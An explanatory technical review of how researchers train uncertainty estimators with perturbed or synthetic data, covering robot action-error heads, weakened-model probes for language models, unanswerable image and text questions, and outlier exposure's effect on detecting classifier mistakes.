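A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that also retrieve four recorded demonstrations resembling the current scene and use them as examples. Replacing these demonstrations with misleading ones is a clean perturbation because it does not change the correct action.

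The researchers freeze the model and train a head to predict its action error. The target is the root mean square difference between the model's planned movements and an expert's, with each dimension divided by its usual spread so that rotations and distances are comparable. The loss compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual errors, so it penalizes predicting 0.2 for an error of 0.1 about as much as predicting 2 for an error of 1.

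The researchers train the head on the same demonstrations they used to adapt the model, so the model's errors are likely to be small. They therefore corrupt the retrieved examples in 30% or 50% of the training cases, depending on the model. The corrupted examples come from a similar scene with a different goal (35%), another task (25%), a later moment of the right task (25%) or a random choice from other tasks (15%). If the model ignores a bad example and acts correctly, the head's training target stays near zero.

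During use, the robot asks an expert for the next action whenever the predicted error exceeds a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold by running complete tasks and testing statistically whether the failure rate stays below a chosen limit. The table compares average success in four groups of simulated household tasks. The figures in brackets are the share of decisions on which the robot asked for help.

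| Model | No help | Help at random | Head trained on clean examples | Head trained with corrupted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 54.9% (20.8%) | 59.5% (33.9%) | 62.8% (20.8%) |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 65.5% (49.0%) | 70.5% (61.7%) | 72.0% (49.0%) |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 60.3% (33.3%) | 67.2% (47.4%) | 68.6% (33.3%) |

Training on the corrupted examples reduced requests for help by 13 to 14 percentage points and slightly raised the success rate. This is good evidence that perturbed training data can make an error predictor more selective. The comparison with random requests also matters, because any robot does better if an expert takes over half of its decisions.

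Task success is still an indirect test of the predicted errors. Liu and colleagues also report a lower average action error whenever the robot acts alone, but their formula averages the predicted errors, not the measured ones. The target also has a weakness. If a robot can reach around a cup on either side and the expert went left, a good movement to the right counts as a large error.

### Heads that measure coverage

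Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, likewise add heads to a fixed robot model, but fit them without errors or perturbed data. A head stores the model's internal features for its training demonstrations and compares each new situation with them. For new features z and stored features Z, the estimate is the variance of a Gaussian process:

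u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here k measures similarity and falls from 1 toward 0 as distance grows, K contains the similarities among the stored demonstrations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. With a single stored demonstration and λ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.01 at that demonstration, 0.75 where the similarity is 0.5, and almost 1 far away. Like a density, the estimate does not depend on whether the model's actions are right.

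Across ten tasks, the better of two such heads ranked tasks by failure rate with a correlation of 0.77. Disagreement between two separately trained models gave 0.75, but counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82. Within tasks, where the count can't help, the two heads ranked failures above successes with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61, and the disagreement score did so with 0.55. The heads mostly detect which tasks lack demonstrations. One head scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of computing time, compared with 38.8 minutes for the disagreement score.

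Keller and colleagues then changed the inputs of a model trained on all ten tasks. When they reworded the instruction, a head that takes only the instruction as input separated the reworded instructions from the originals perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Heads that take only a camera image or the robot's position stayed at 0.50, which is chance level, because their inputs had not changed. An operator can use these heads to identify which input is unfamiliar, but not to predict whether the robot will fail, because a reworded instruction still calls for the same movement.

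Unfamiliarity still helped somewhat to predict where help would be useful. In tests with perturbed inputs, one of the heads was better than the disagreement score at choosing which situations within a task to hand to a stronger model. The stronger model had trained on the same kinds of perturbation, so it had an advantage in exactly the situations that the heads flag.

### Copying a slower estimator

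A head can also get its targets from a slower uncertainty method, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. The teacher might be a dropout network that makes 50 predictions for each input, and the head learns to output their spread in a single pass. Distillation needs no correct answers, so researchers can use any perturbed input, including one at x = 7. The head in FoMo-X reached a rank correlation of about 0.99 with its dropout teacher on synthetic tasks.

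That figure measures how well the head copies its teacher. How well the head tracks error depends mostly on the teacher. In the test by Lahlou and colleagues, dropout had a rank correlation of 0.287 with the error on images of house numbers. If a head had a rank correlation of 0.99 with dropout on the same images, its own correlation with the error would lie between 0.15 and 0.42, because the three correlations must be consistent with one another.

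If all members of an ensemble make the same mistake, as in the example by Jiménez and colleagues, both the ensemble and a head trained to match its members' disagreement will report low epistemic uncertainty on the inputs where they make it. A head trained on held-out errors from those inputs would receive large targets.

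## Artificial uncertainty in language models and vision-language models

A capable language model makes few errors on existing labelled questions, some of which may have been in its training data. That leaves little data for a head trained on the model's errors. Harder questions are expensive to write, and models quickly improve on them. The graduate-level science questions in GPQA cost about $120,000, and the best accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

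For language models, the uncertainty head is often a probe, a small classifier that is usually a single linear layer. It takes a hidden state (the numbers the network computes at one position in the text) and outputs the probability that the model's answer is right. If nearly all the training answers are right, the probe may output a high probability even on questions the model usually gets wrong.

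### Weakening the model until it fails

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, propose damaging the model slightly so that it fails on easy questions:

1. Make a weakened copy of the model.
2. Run the copy on easy questions with known answers, and record its hidden states and whether each answer is right.
3. Train a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is right.
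4. Discard the copy and use the probe on the original model.

The probe is trained to predict a measured error, as in the method of Lahlou and colleagues, but the error comes from a weakened copy of the model on which the probe will be used. The method therefore works only if the copy's hidden states when it fails on an easy question resemble the original's when it fails on a hard one. This is why the method weakens the same model instead of using a different, worse one. *HACK* (2025) supports this choice, since its probes detected a model's false answers less well when trained on data that was not specific to that model.

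One way to weaken the model is to apply dropout in its attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. The other way is unlearning, which reverses ordinary training. Each step changes the parameters θ in the direction that increases the loss ℓ on a set of questions:

θ ← θ + λ · ∇ℓ(θ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and λ is the step size. The researchers ran 600 to 1,000 such steps on science questions, with a penalty that kept the parameters close to their original values.

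A probe's performance can depend on where the noise is added. On GPQA, one probe for Llama-3.1-8B had a Brier score of 0.267 with dropout in the attention layers and 0.550 with dropout in the feed-forward layers (lower is better). Hager and colleagues suggest that noise added earlier passes through more of the model's normal processing, so the result looks more like real uncertainty.

### Choosing the strength without hard questions

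A stronger perturbation causes more failures and so lowers the probe's average output. The right strength depends on how often the original model will fail in use, which nobody knows in advance. Hager and colleagues choose the strength at which the probe's outputs on easy questions have the largest variance. A probe that always outputs 0.95 has a variance of 0, while one that outputs 0.3 for half the questions and 0.9 for the other half has a variance of 0.09. This rule gave dropout rates between 0.10 and 0.16.

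For Llama, a larger spread on easy questions was associated with a better Brier score on 100 GPQA questions set aside for this check. But the rule does not exclude meaningless variation, since a probe that outputs 0 or 1 at random has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible.

The team also chose gradient ascent by comparing unlearning methods on a mixture of 200 easy questions and 200 from GPQA. That choice therefore relied on hard questions, although the choice of perturbation strength did not.

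### Results on hard questions

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The probes were trained on 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions, half about science and half about common sense. A smaller Llama model had answered all of them correctly. Each of the three models got more than 90% right, so the ordinary probe, trained on the undamaged model, still had a few wrong answers to learn from.

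The hard questions were 198 questions from GPQA and the science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader exam. For each model, one probe used the hidden state just before the answer and another used the state just after it, which makes 12 settings. Dropout improved the Brier score (lower is better) in 11 of them, and unlearning improved it in 10. The table shows the scores of the probes that used the state after the answer. The last column, calculated from each model's accuracy, is the score for giving that accuracy as the confidence on every question.

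| Questions and model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout | Constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| GPQA, Gemma | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
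| MMLU-Pro, Gemma | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.249 |

For Llama on GPQA, dropout more than halved the score, from 0.494 to 0.227. But stating a confidence of 0.247 for every question would give a score of 0.186. The dropout probes beat this constant in only 2 of the 12 settings.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the constant requires knowing the model's accuracy on the hard questions. A constant of 0.5 doesn't require this and always scores 0.25. The ordinary probes beat it in one setting, the unlearning probes in two and the dropout probes in four.

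The constant also helps to explain the improvement. A Brier score equals the score of the true-accuracy constant, plus a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on GPQA, the miscalibration term exceeded the separation term by 0.308 with the ordinary probe and by 0.041 with dropout. This change reflects better calibration, as the expected calibration error fell from 0.551 to 0.179. Better separation cannot explain it, because the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.624.

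Dropout lowered the AUROC in six of the 12 settings and raised it in the other six. The AUROC fell in five of the six settings that used the state after the answer, where the ordinary probes had mostly ranked better to begin with. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a single AUROC has a standard error of almost 0.05 and many of these differences could be chance. Unlearning raised the AUROC in only four settings. Hager and colleagues compare the method to recalibrating a finished model, except that it needs no hard calibration data. Such recalibration is useful when a system has to report a believable probability, but it helps little in choosing which answers to check.

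### The cost on easy questions

A probe that lowers its confidence on hard questions may also lower it on easy ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions that the three models answer with 93% to 98% accuracy, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six settings. In the worst case, for Phi-4, the score rose from 0.026 to 0.119. The calibration error in that setting was 0.267, so the probe's average confidence was about 0.71, although the model was right 98% of the time.

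Whether dropout improves results overall depends on the mix of questions. With the Llama probe that used the state after the answer, dropout gained 0.267 on GPQA and lost 0.035 on ARC-Easy, so it helps overall if more than about 12% of the questions are as hard as GPQA. With the Phi-4 probe that used the state before the answer, dropout gained 0.012 and lost 0.093, so that share would have to exceed 89%.

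Unlearning did better on easy questions, matching or beating the ordinary probe in five of six settings. (The published results for its two Phi-4 probes are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error.) The results on easy questions also help rule out a shortcut. The team unlearned only science questions, so a probe could have learned to expect wrong answers on science questions but not on common-sense ones. Such a probe would have been badly underconfident on ARC-Easy, which consists of science questions.

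### Ambiguous questions as a substitute

Hager and colleagues tested a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged and trains the probe on questions that nobody can answer. They used 1,000 questions that human annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. The probes improved the Brier score in eight of 12 settings, and all four failures were with Phi-4. The AUROC fell in seven settings, and for Llama on GPQA it dropped from 0.685 to 0.435, which is below chance.

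They conclude that ambiguity, an aleatoric kind of uncertainty, is too different from missing knowledge for a probe to transfer between them. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the ambiguous questions were open questions about Wikipedia topics, while the test questions were multiple-choice science questions. A fairer test would use clear and ambiguous versions of similar science questions. The eight improvements do show that a better Brier score alone is weak evidence that a probe has found the right signal.

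### Editing a picture until the question has no answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a more direct perturbation. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) remove an object from a picture, using one program to find and mask it and another to fill the hole with plausible background. GPT-4V then writes a question about the object that can be answered from the original picture but not from the edited one, and the training target for the edited picture is "I don't know". The dataset has about 178,000 questions, including unanswerable ones about unedited pictures, such as what will happen next.

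Each unanswerable question has an answerable partner, so a model cannot succeed by always declining. But it might learn to detect traces of the editing rather than the object's absence. To check for this, the researchers also made pictures with objects irrelevant to the question removed, which should leave the answer unchanged. Adding these pictures made little difference to performance, so the researchers left them out.

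A larger problem is that the labels are often wrong. One of the researchers inspected about 6,000 edited test examples and found that roughly 1,200 were invalid, for instance because the program had failed to remove the object. The researchers deleted these but did not check the training set in the same way. If the training set has a similar error rate, about a fifth of the training examples made by this process have the wrong label.

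On the dataset's own test questions, the fine-tuning still raised Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy from 64% to 79% and reduced its expected calibration error from 0.79 to 0.31. Fine-tuning on ordinary image questions left accuracy at 63%, and having the original model decline to answer whenever its own probability was low gave 67%. On a separate set of unanswerable questions, the fine-tuning raised accuracy from 41% to 61%.

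Training on Chandu and colleagues' dataset alone lowered scores on ordinary questions. On VQAv2, a standard test, the score fell from 73.0 to 69.8, but mixing in ordinary training data raised it to 77.3, the same as with ordinary data alone. On AMBER, which tests whether a model describes things that aren't in the picture, the score fell from 87.7 to 81.3, and mixing restored it only to 85.9. Chandu and colleagues suspect this is because their dataset has no unanswerable questions about the properties of missing objects.

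They call the uncertainty about a removed object epistemic, but under the definitions used here it is aleatoric, because the edited picture does not determine the answer. A model trained on this label learns to detect information missing from the input rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

### Probes for misread text

A vision-language model can also misread a clearly visible sign. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) train probes to detect such errors in two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B. They train the probes on the models' real mistakes and use perturbed inputs only for testing. The best version trains one small network on each layer's hidden states and takes a majority vote of the five that do best on validation data.

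The researchers trained probes on HierText, a collection of photographs containing text, then altered its test examples in four ways. They covered text with white boxes, added noise to the pixels, rewrote questions to ask about text that does not exist, and put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the model's answer. Abstention accuracy, the share of examples in which the probe rejects a wrong answer or accepts a right one, averaged 0.825. In seven of eight cases, the layer-vote probes did better on the altered examples than on the originals.

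The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect uncertainty in general, but the measure makes the test easier than it looks. Nearly every attempted answer to a question about nonexistent text is wrong, so a probe that always abstained would score close to 1.

Moving to a different real dataset was much harder. For Qwen, the layer-vote probes averaged 0.750 on the four datasets they had trained on, but only 0.615 on datasets they had not seen. Asking the model the same question five times and measuring how much the answers agreed gave 0.650 on the unseen datasets and needed no training beyond choosing a threshold. The altered HierText examples came from the same collection of photographs, so success on them is weak evidence that the probes will work on new kinds of pictures. Variety in the training data helped, since probes trained on the broadest dataset transferred best.

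Perturbations can also provide an uncertainty estimate without training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-o*, rephrase the question, rotate or blur the image, and measure how much the answers vary. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested a similar method on 12 models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.71, the same as sampling ten answers to the unchanged input. Showing the model its own answer and asking whether it was true also gave 0.71, with less than a fifth of the computation.

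### Invented names

Researchers can make a text question unanswerable by changing a single name. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) take the question "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and replace the title with *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The rest of the question stays the same, so its wording gives no extra clue that the question is unanswerable.

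Rather than train a model on these pairs, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states for real and invented names. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states while the model answered other questions made it decline more often. The corresponding difference between clear and ambiguous questions had a similar effect on questions about invented names, so the two differences share a component. This is compatible with the poor results of the ambiguity probes, because a model can decline ambiguous questions and questions about invented names in much the same way even if ambiguity does not indicate which science answers are wrong.

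Invented names are useful proxies only if models respond to them as they do to real names they know little about. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare real concepts, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones.

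This is good evidence that a model that declines questions about invented concepts will often decline questions about rare ones too, but it does not show that the model declines the ones it would get wrong. Every model should answer "I don't know" about an invented novel, but whether a model should say so about a rare real novel depends on what it has learned. Jung and Gonen also found that the models that declined most often on invented concepts tended to decline more often on real ones.

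*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that have little connection to what the model has learned about the subject from those that grow out of real associations. A Llama model trained to refuse questions that led to the first kind also refused 82% of new ones. Training on the second kind generalised poorly because the hidden states had no common pattern to learn. An invented name has few learned associations, so it probably resembles the first kind and gives little practice with the second.

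### Missing premises and corrupted passages

Other methods remove information from the question or from the passages retrieved to help answer it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains on mathematics problems and unanswerable variants of them. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test set, replaces a price in a passage with "an undisclosed amount". *OCC-RAG* (2026) builds a training set in which some passages lack the evidence needed, with "Not enough information" as the target. General training recipes now include such data too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, includes questions labelled "[IDK]" because public sources cannot reliably settle them.

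As with image outliers, the difficulty of the corrupted examples matters. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested four models on legal questions after replacing the passages needed to answer them. The models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the replacements were random, but they were confused much more often by passages on the same topic. Training only on random passages would therefore mostly teach models a distinction they can already make.

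Plausible falsehoods are even harder for models to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a believable wrong one, and found that instructing small models to abstain did not work. Such a passage can look complete, so a model can detect the change only if it already knows something about the answer.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect a missing premise but continue reasoning anyway. Its remedy is to train the model to state whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to reward it for stopping if it is not. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, reward short reasoning about whether a task contains all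 the necessary information. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average without reducing the ability to answer complete questions.

Learned caution can also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without this instruction at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

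*DeclineCraft* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to abstain with their original versions on 1,000 questions. For one model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The fine-tuned model declined 395 of these questions, 43.2% of which the original had answered correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 52.2%, compared with 50.3% for the original. Fine-tuning made the model much more cautious but only slightly better at choosing which questions to decline.

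## How well proxy-trained uncertainty tracks actual error

People use uncertainty scores to detect unusual inputs, to predict which of the model's answers are wrong, and to predict how wrong they are. Most of the proxy labels described so far train an estimator to detect unusual inputs, but someone deciding which answers to check needs to know which are likely to be wrong, or by how much. How useful these labels are depends on how often the unusual inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong.

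### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A classifier that has learned to tell cars from trucks can meet four kinds of input:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear photo of a truck, labelled "truck" | A pickup truck seen head-on, labelled "car" |
| Unfamiliar input | A truck in thick fog, still labelled "truck" | A dog, labelled "truck" |

A perfect OOD detector separates the table's two rows, while a perfect error detector separates its two columns. Among the unfamiliar inputs, fog alters the picture but not the correct answer, a change researchers call covariate shift. A dog belongs to a new class, so every answer the model can give is wrong.

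Suppose the classifier gets 20 of 80 familiar photos wrong, but only 2 of 20 photos from an unfamiliar camera, which happen to be easy. A detector that scores every unfamiliar photo 1 and every familiar photo 0 has a perfect AUROC of 1 for OOD detection. Its AUROC for error detection is 0.43 (counting ties as half), which is worse than guessing. If an operator sends the 20 highest-scoring photos to an expert, the error rate on the other 80 is 25%, compared with 22% for all 100. With a perfect ranking of errors, the rate on the other 80 would be 2.5%.

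If the 20 unfamiliar photos show dogs instead, the classifier gets all of them wrong. The same detector now has an AUROC of 0.75 for errors, and removing the 20 photos it scores highest lowers the error rate from 40% to 25%. The detector identifies unfamiliar photos equally well in both cases, but it is useful for finding errors only in the second.

The size of the error matters too. Suppose one prediction has a 90% chance of being off by 0.1, another has a 10% chance of being off by 20, and both are otherwise exact. The first is much more likely to be wrong, but its expected error is only 0.09, compared with 2 for the second. For classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong, one can set a penalty for each kind of mistake. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) sets a penalty of β for accepting a wrong answer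 on a familiar input and 1 − β for accepting any answer on an OOD input.

### Specialised scores against plain confidence

The simplest uncertainty score for a classifier is its highest class probability, often called softmax confidence. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared it with methods from four research fields, all meant to detect a classifier's failures. They tested on six image datasets, covering familiar images, unseen subclasses of familiar classes, 15 kinds of image corruption and new classes.

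Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the model's answer, and risk is the error rate on those inputs. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers four questions and gets one wrong, and the system accepts answers in order of confidence, highest first. If the wrong answer has the second-highest confidence, the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.27. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the average is 0.06.

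No specialised method beat softmax confidence across the full range of tests. The table compares softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, a popular OOD score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, relative to the usual spread of those features. The numbers are AURC values for a vision transformer classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
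|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen subclasses | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The OOD score performs better only on some of the tests with new classes. Jaeger and colleagues excluded familiar images that the classifier got wrong from these tests, so a score was not penalized for failing to flag those errors. On unseen subclasses, where the classifier can still be right, the Mahalanobis distance did worse, more than doubling the AURC.

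The benchmark also included ConfidNet, an uncertainty head that predicts the probability the classifier gives to the true class. With the same small convolutional network, ConfidNet had a lower AURC than softmax confidence on familiar tissue slides (0.005 versus 0.010) but a much higher AURC on familiar wildlife photos (0.143 versus 0.062). A training target based on the model's own errors therefore does not guarantee a better ranking.

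Jaeger and colleagues averaged 50 predictions from dropout networks but did not test deep ensembles. Averaging lowered the convolutional network's AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.093 to 0.081, but raised the vision transformer's AURC on tissue slides under distribution shift from 0.063 to 0.304. A deep ensemble is a demanding baseline, since Lahlou and colleagues' error predictor ranked errors only modestly better than one did.

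### Outlier exposure makes ordinary mistakes harder to find

The methods in that benchmark did not train on outliers. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of doing so by training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without outlier exposure, using 300,000 random images as outliers. Outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for error detection in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.0005 to 0.021. The largest drop was for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, from 0.885 to 0.864.

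These losses are small, but they are larger at the strict thresholds a cautious user might choose. The table includes OpenMix, a modified form of outlier exposure that Zhu and colleagues propose. For mistakes, the table gives the share of wrong predictions accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions on CIFAR-10. For OOD images, it gives the share accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, averaged over six OOD datasets.

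| Training | Mistakes accepted, WideResNet | OOD images accepted, WideResNet | Mistakes accepted, ResNet-110 | OOD images accepted, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 51.7% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% | 46.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% | 39.6% | 39.7% |

With outlier exposure, the WideResNet detects almost every OOD image but fewer of its own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to two related effects. Outlier exposure lowers the network's confidence on images it classifies correctly, so their confidence scores overlap more with those of misclassified images. It also packs the features of each class more tightly, which helps separate outliers from the classes but removes information about which familiar images are difficult. The density-ratio optimum is consistent with this explanation, because a familiar image that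 resembles the outliers loses confidence whether or not the classifier gets it right.

Energy scores and several other OOD methods also did worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, a 2026 paper on detecting failures in models with several kinds of input, cites other studies that found the same pattern. But many papers on outlier training do not measure how well their scores find mistakes. For example, *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to outlier exposure that pushes confidence on outliers further below confidence on familiar images. It reports OOD detection and classification accuracy, but not how well the scores rank the classifier's mistakes.

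### Accuracy under covariate shift

Outlier exposure can also cause new mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it, three times each. They tested the networks on pictures of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

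This is a serious drawback, because the ordinary network often classifies the shifted images correctly. A network trained to be uncertain on a broad set of unfamiliar images may stop recognising familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

The size of the drop probably depends on which outliers were used in training. In this experiment they came from ImageNet, as did the pictures in STL-10 and many of those in CINIC-10, so the network may have learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier. That would not explain a loss of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Repeating the test with outliers from several unrelated sources would help show how general the problem is.

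Training on perturbed images can improve both accuracy and confidence estimates if the images keep their original labels. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a training recipe on CIFAR-100 that adds techniques one at a time. The last technique trains the network to classify images correctly despite strong pixel-level changes. It raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.7%. It also lowered the AURC of softmax confidence from 0.182 to 0.173 when familiar images were mixed with similar OOD images, and from 0.368 to 0.314 when they were mixed with very different ones. When a perturbed image's correct label is known, training the model to predict it may help more than training the model to be uncertain.

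### Uncertain does not mean unfamiliar

Many OOD detectors use the uncertainty or features of an ordinary classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues mainly argue that neither can reliably identify inputs from a different distribution, because a classifier only learns what it needs to tell its own classes apart. When they trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, its confidence that dogs were trucks was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. In another network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

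Uncertainty can also be high on familiar inputs. Some ImageNet photos show several objects but have only one label, and classifiers are much less confident on these than on other ImageNet photos. Uncertainty scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a failure if the goal is to find new classes, but if the goal is to find wrong answers, uncertainty should be high on a photo with several possible labels.

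Training an extra class on outliers helps only if those outliers resemble the OOD inputs the model later receives. In one test, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

The researchers also doubt that ensembles and other epistemic estimates solve the problem. They argue that with enough training data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero on every input, including pictures of new classes. They fitted an approximate Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks to a fixed network's features, and its OOD detection got worse as the training set grew.

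This argument works for a model whose parameters the data determine completely, such as the single linear layer in their test. It is weaker for flexible networks, which can give the same outputs on all the training data but different ones elsewhere, as in Young's example.

### Mixing outliers with training images

OpenMix changes outlier exposure in two ways. It adds a background class for outliers, here called "reject", and it blends each outlier x_out with a training image x from class y:

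x̌ = λx + (1 − λ)x_out, with target λ for class y and 1 − λ for "reject"

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a blend of 70% truck and 30% outlier has a target of 0.7 for "truck" and 0.3 for "reject". At test time, the confidence score is the highest probability among the real classes.

Blending moves the outliers closer to the training data, where most mistakes occur, and gives the network examples that lie between confident answers. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.901 with ordinary training, 0.912 with a reject class alone and 0.921 with a reject class and blending. When Zhu and colleagues blended the images but kept the uniform target of outlier exposure, the AUROC fell to 0.871. Whether blending helped therefore depended on the form of the proxy label.

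A comparison with RegMixup, which blends training images only with each other, suggests that OpenMix's better error detection is not explained by its higher accuracy. OpenMix raised the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.9% to 97.2%. RegMixup reached 97.1% but accepted 37.5% of the mistakes, compared with 22.1% for OpenMix.

The improvement extended to perturbations not used in training. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, OpenMix raised the ResNet-110's average AUROC for detecting errors from 0.733 to 0.804. Even Gaussian noise worked as the outlier set, although real images worked better. This is the best evidence among these studies that training on synthetic inputs can help a classifier detect its own errors. Error detection still conflicted with OOD detection, since OpenMix accepted about five to seven times as many OOD images as outlier exposure did.

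### Combining two scores

One can also leave the classifier unchanged and combine a score for errors with a score for unfamiliarity. Xia and Bouganis tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. One of their unfamiliarity scores was the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector. It separated correctly classified familiar images from pictures of colorectal tissue with an AUROC of 0.973, and from random noise with an AUROC of 0.974. For separating wrong predictions on familiar images from right ones, its AUROC was 0.481, about chance, while softmax confidence reached 0.904.

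Their method, called SIRC, combines a confidence score S₁ with an unfamiliarity score S₂ that is lower for unusual inputs:

C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible confidence. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on familiar data, then a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. A higher C means more trust in the prediction.

When the classifier's confidence is 0.9, C is −0.105 if S₂ is at its usual mean, −0.2 if S₂ is three standard deviations below it, and −2.1 if S₂ is six below. A familiar input with a confidence of 0.6 gets −0.42. The unfamiliarity score therefore has little effect on C for ordinary inputs, but it can outweigh high confidence for very unusual ones.

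SIRC lowered the AUROC for mistakes on familiar inputs by less than 0.002. With a different unfamiliarity score, based on the part of the features that lies outside the usual directions of variation, it raised the AUROC on random noise from 0.893 to 0.982. The average over nine OOD datasets rose from 0.910 to 0.926, but the AUROC on new classes similar to the training classes did not improve (0.856 before, 0.855 after). Xia and Bouganis set a and b without any OOD data, which makes the method easy to use when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like.

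Li, Sha and colleagues keep the two scores separate and accept a prediction only if each score exceeds its own threshold. The table shows the AURC on mixtures of familiar and OOD images, with every accepted OOD image counted as an error.

| Familiar and OOD images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Both, best thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and similar OOD images | 0.203 | 0.340 | 0.202 |
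| CIFAR-100 and very different ones | 0.368 | 0.465 | 0.355 |
| ImageNet and similar OOD images | 0.241 | 0.252 | 0.226 |
| ImageNet and very different ones | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.077 |

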